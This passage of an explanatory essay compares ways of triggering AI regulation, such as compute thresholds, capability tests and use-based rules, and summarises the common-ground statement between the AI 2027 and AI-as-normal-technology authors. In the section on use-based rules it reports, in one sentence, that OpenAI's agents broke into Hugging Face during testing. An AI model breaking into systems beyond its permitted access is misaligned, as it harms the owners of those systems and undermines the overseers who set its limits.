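Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took an estimated 5.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Reaching the European threshold would take about 17 times as much computation, and reaching the American one would take about 170 times as much.

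This kind of trigger assumes that danger comes with scale. If that is right, the trigger has three advantages: a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, officials can check the estimate against chips and electricity, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is.

If the critics are right, the danger could come from systems trained with less computation than the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a brain-like system. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that card would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. To cover such a system, a law would have to apply to nearly everyone with a good gaming computer. The American revenue test has a similar gap, because a start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no product to sell would avoid the heaviest duties, however much computation it used.

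Even defenders of LLMs should expect the 10²⁶ compute threshold to become a worse guide to capability over time. Mondaq reports a projection that the number of models above it will grow from a handful today to about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030, when many of them may no longer be among the most capable. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The measure of computation leaves out anything added after training, such as the harness that raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

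Casper and colleagues defend these thresholds for process rules. They argue that a misplaced threshold would make some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, but that knowing who is training large models is worth that burden. They would want much more care before using the same threshold to forbid anything. The EU also treats its threshold as a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is safe, and the Commission can bring a smaller model under the rules because of its abilities or number of users.

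A trigger based on *capability* applies to any kind of system, including LLMs, JEPAs and designs nobody has thought of yet. But it needs good tests, and a model can be tested only after at least some of its training, when the company may already have a dangerous model. A recent federal order sets no numerical threshold for its voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as frontier models.

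Lawmakers also avoid taking sides about LLMs when they base a rule's trigger on how a system is used, because software that rejects job applicants can treat them unfairly whatever method it uses. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent is roughly this kind of rule. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the law only if it intends its system to be used to make such images or offers a system that foreseeably allows that use without adequate safeguards, so the ability to make them isn't enough.

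Use-based rules have had less success in the United States. This May, Colorado replaced its law on AI in important decisions with a weaker one based on notices, which removed many safety and testing requirements, according to the privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that several states do regulate companion chatbots. Use-based rules also miss dangers that arise before anyone uses a product, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested.

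Regulators could therefore use different triggers for different purposes. The amount of computation is good enough for deciding who has to register and report. Tests could determine which of the registered models need stronger safeguards, and rules about use could protect job applicants and patients regardless of a model's computation or test results. This combination would still miss a small project with a new method, unless someone inside reported it or an incident exposed it.

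### What the rival forecasters agree on

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground with the *AI 2027* scenario is hard to find. Two months after publishing it, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), identifies quite a lot of agreement. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft, and the magazine Asterisk published the statement.

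The two groups' forecasts for the next few years overlap because both think AI will remain an ordinary technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can therefore do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups thought strong AGI probably wouldn't exist before 2029. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their own view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

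The groups also agreed that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. The first part has held up well, since Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 came a year early. Their shared forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 looks less safe. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly refute it, because Alpöge steered the work, but Claude's August result involved hardly any human help and comes close to refuting it if mathematics counts as science.

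On policy, they agreed that:

- nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow people's intentions, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned;
- today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions;
- developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during training as well as afterwards;
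- the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers;
- governments need experts who can follow what the industry is doing;
- the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good;
- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

California's law already covers part of this list, and Illinois's audits will cover a little more, but neither requires auditors to examine a model during training. The agreement on secrecy is the most demanding item for the laboratories, because it calls for them to tell the public promptly about the latest trends in what their AI can do.

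The statement doesn't cover open models, limits on who may develop AI, or how much delay would be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere against restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers. They think such limits are hard to enforce and make society fragile, because a flaw in a model everybody uses could affect everybody at once. Open models also let more defenders study and repair their systems. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research would see openness very differently, because publishing the weights of a model that could do this would let anyone with enough chips continue the process.

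*AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one where people stay in control, the leading American laboratory slows down and the government puts rival laboratories' computing power under the same project. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend this, but the ending shows how much concentration of power it suggests might be needed for survival. Narayanan and Kapoor would count that concentration among the dangers.

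Worried experts and sceptics view delay differently because their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ. Suppose a one-year pause would remove a tenth of that risk. For the median worried expert, who put the risk at 20% after the eight-week debate, the pause would remove two percentage points. For the median sceptic, at 0.12%, it would remove 0.012 points, about 170 times less. The two could agree on what medicines and income would be lost and still disagree about whether the pause was worthwhile.
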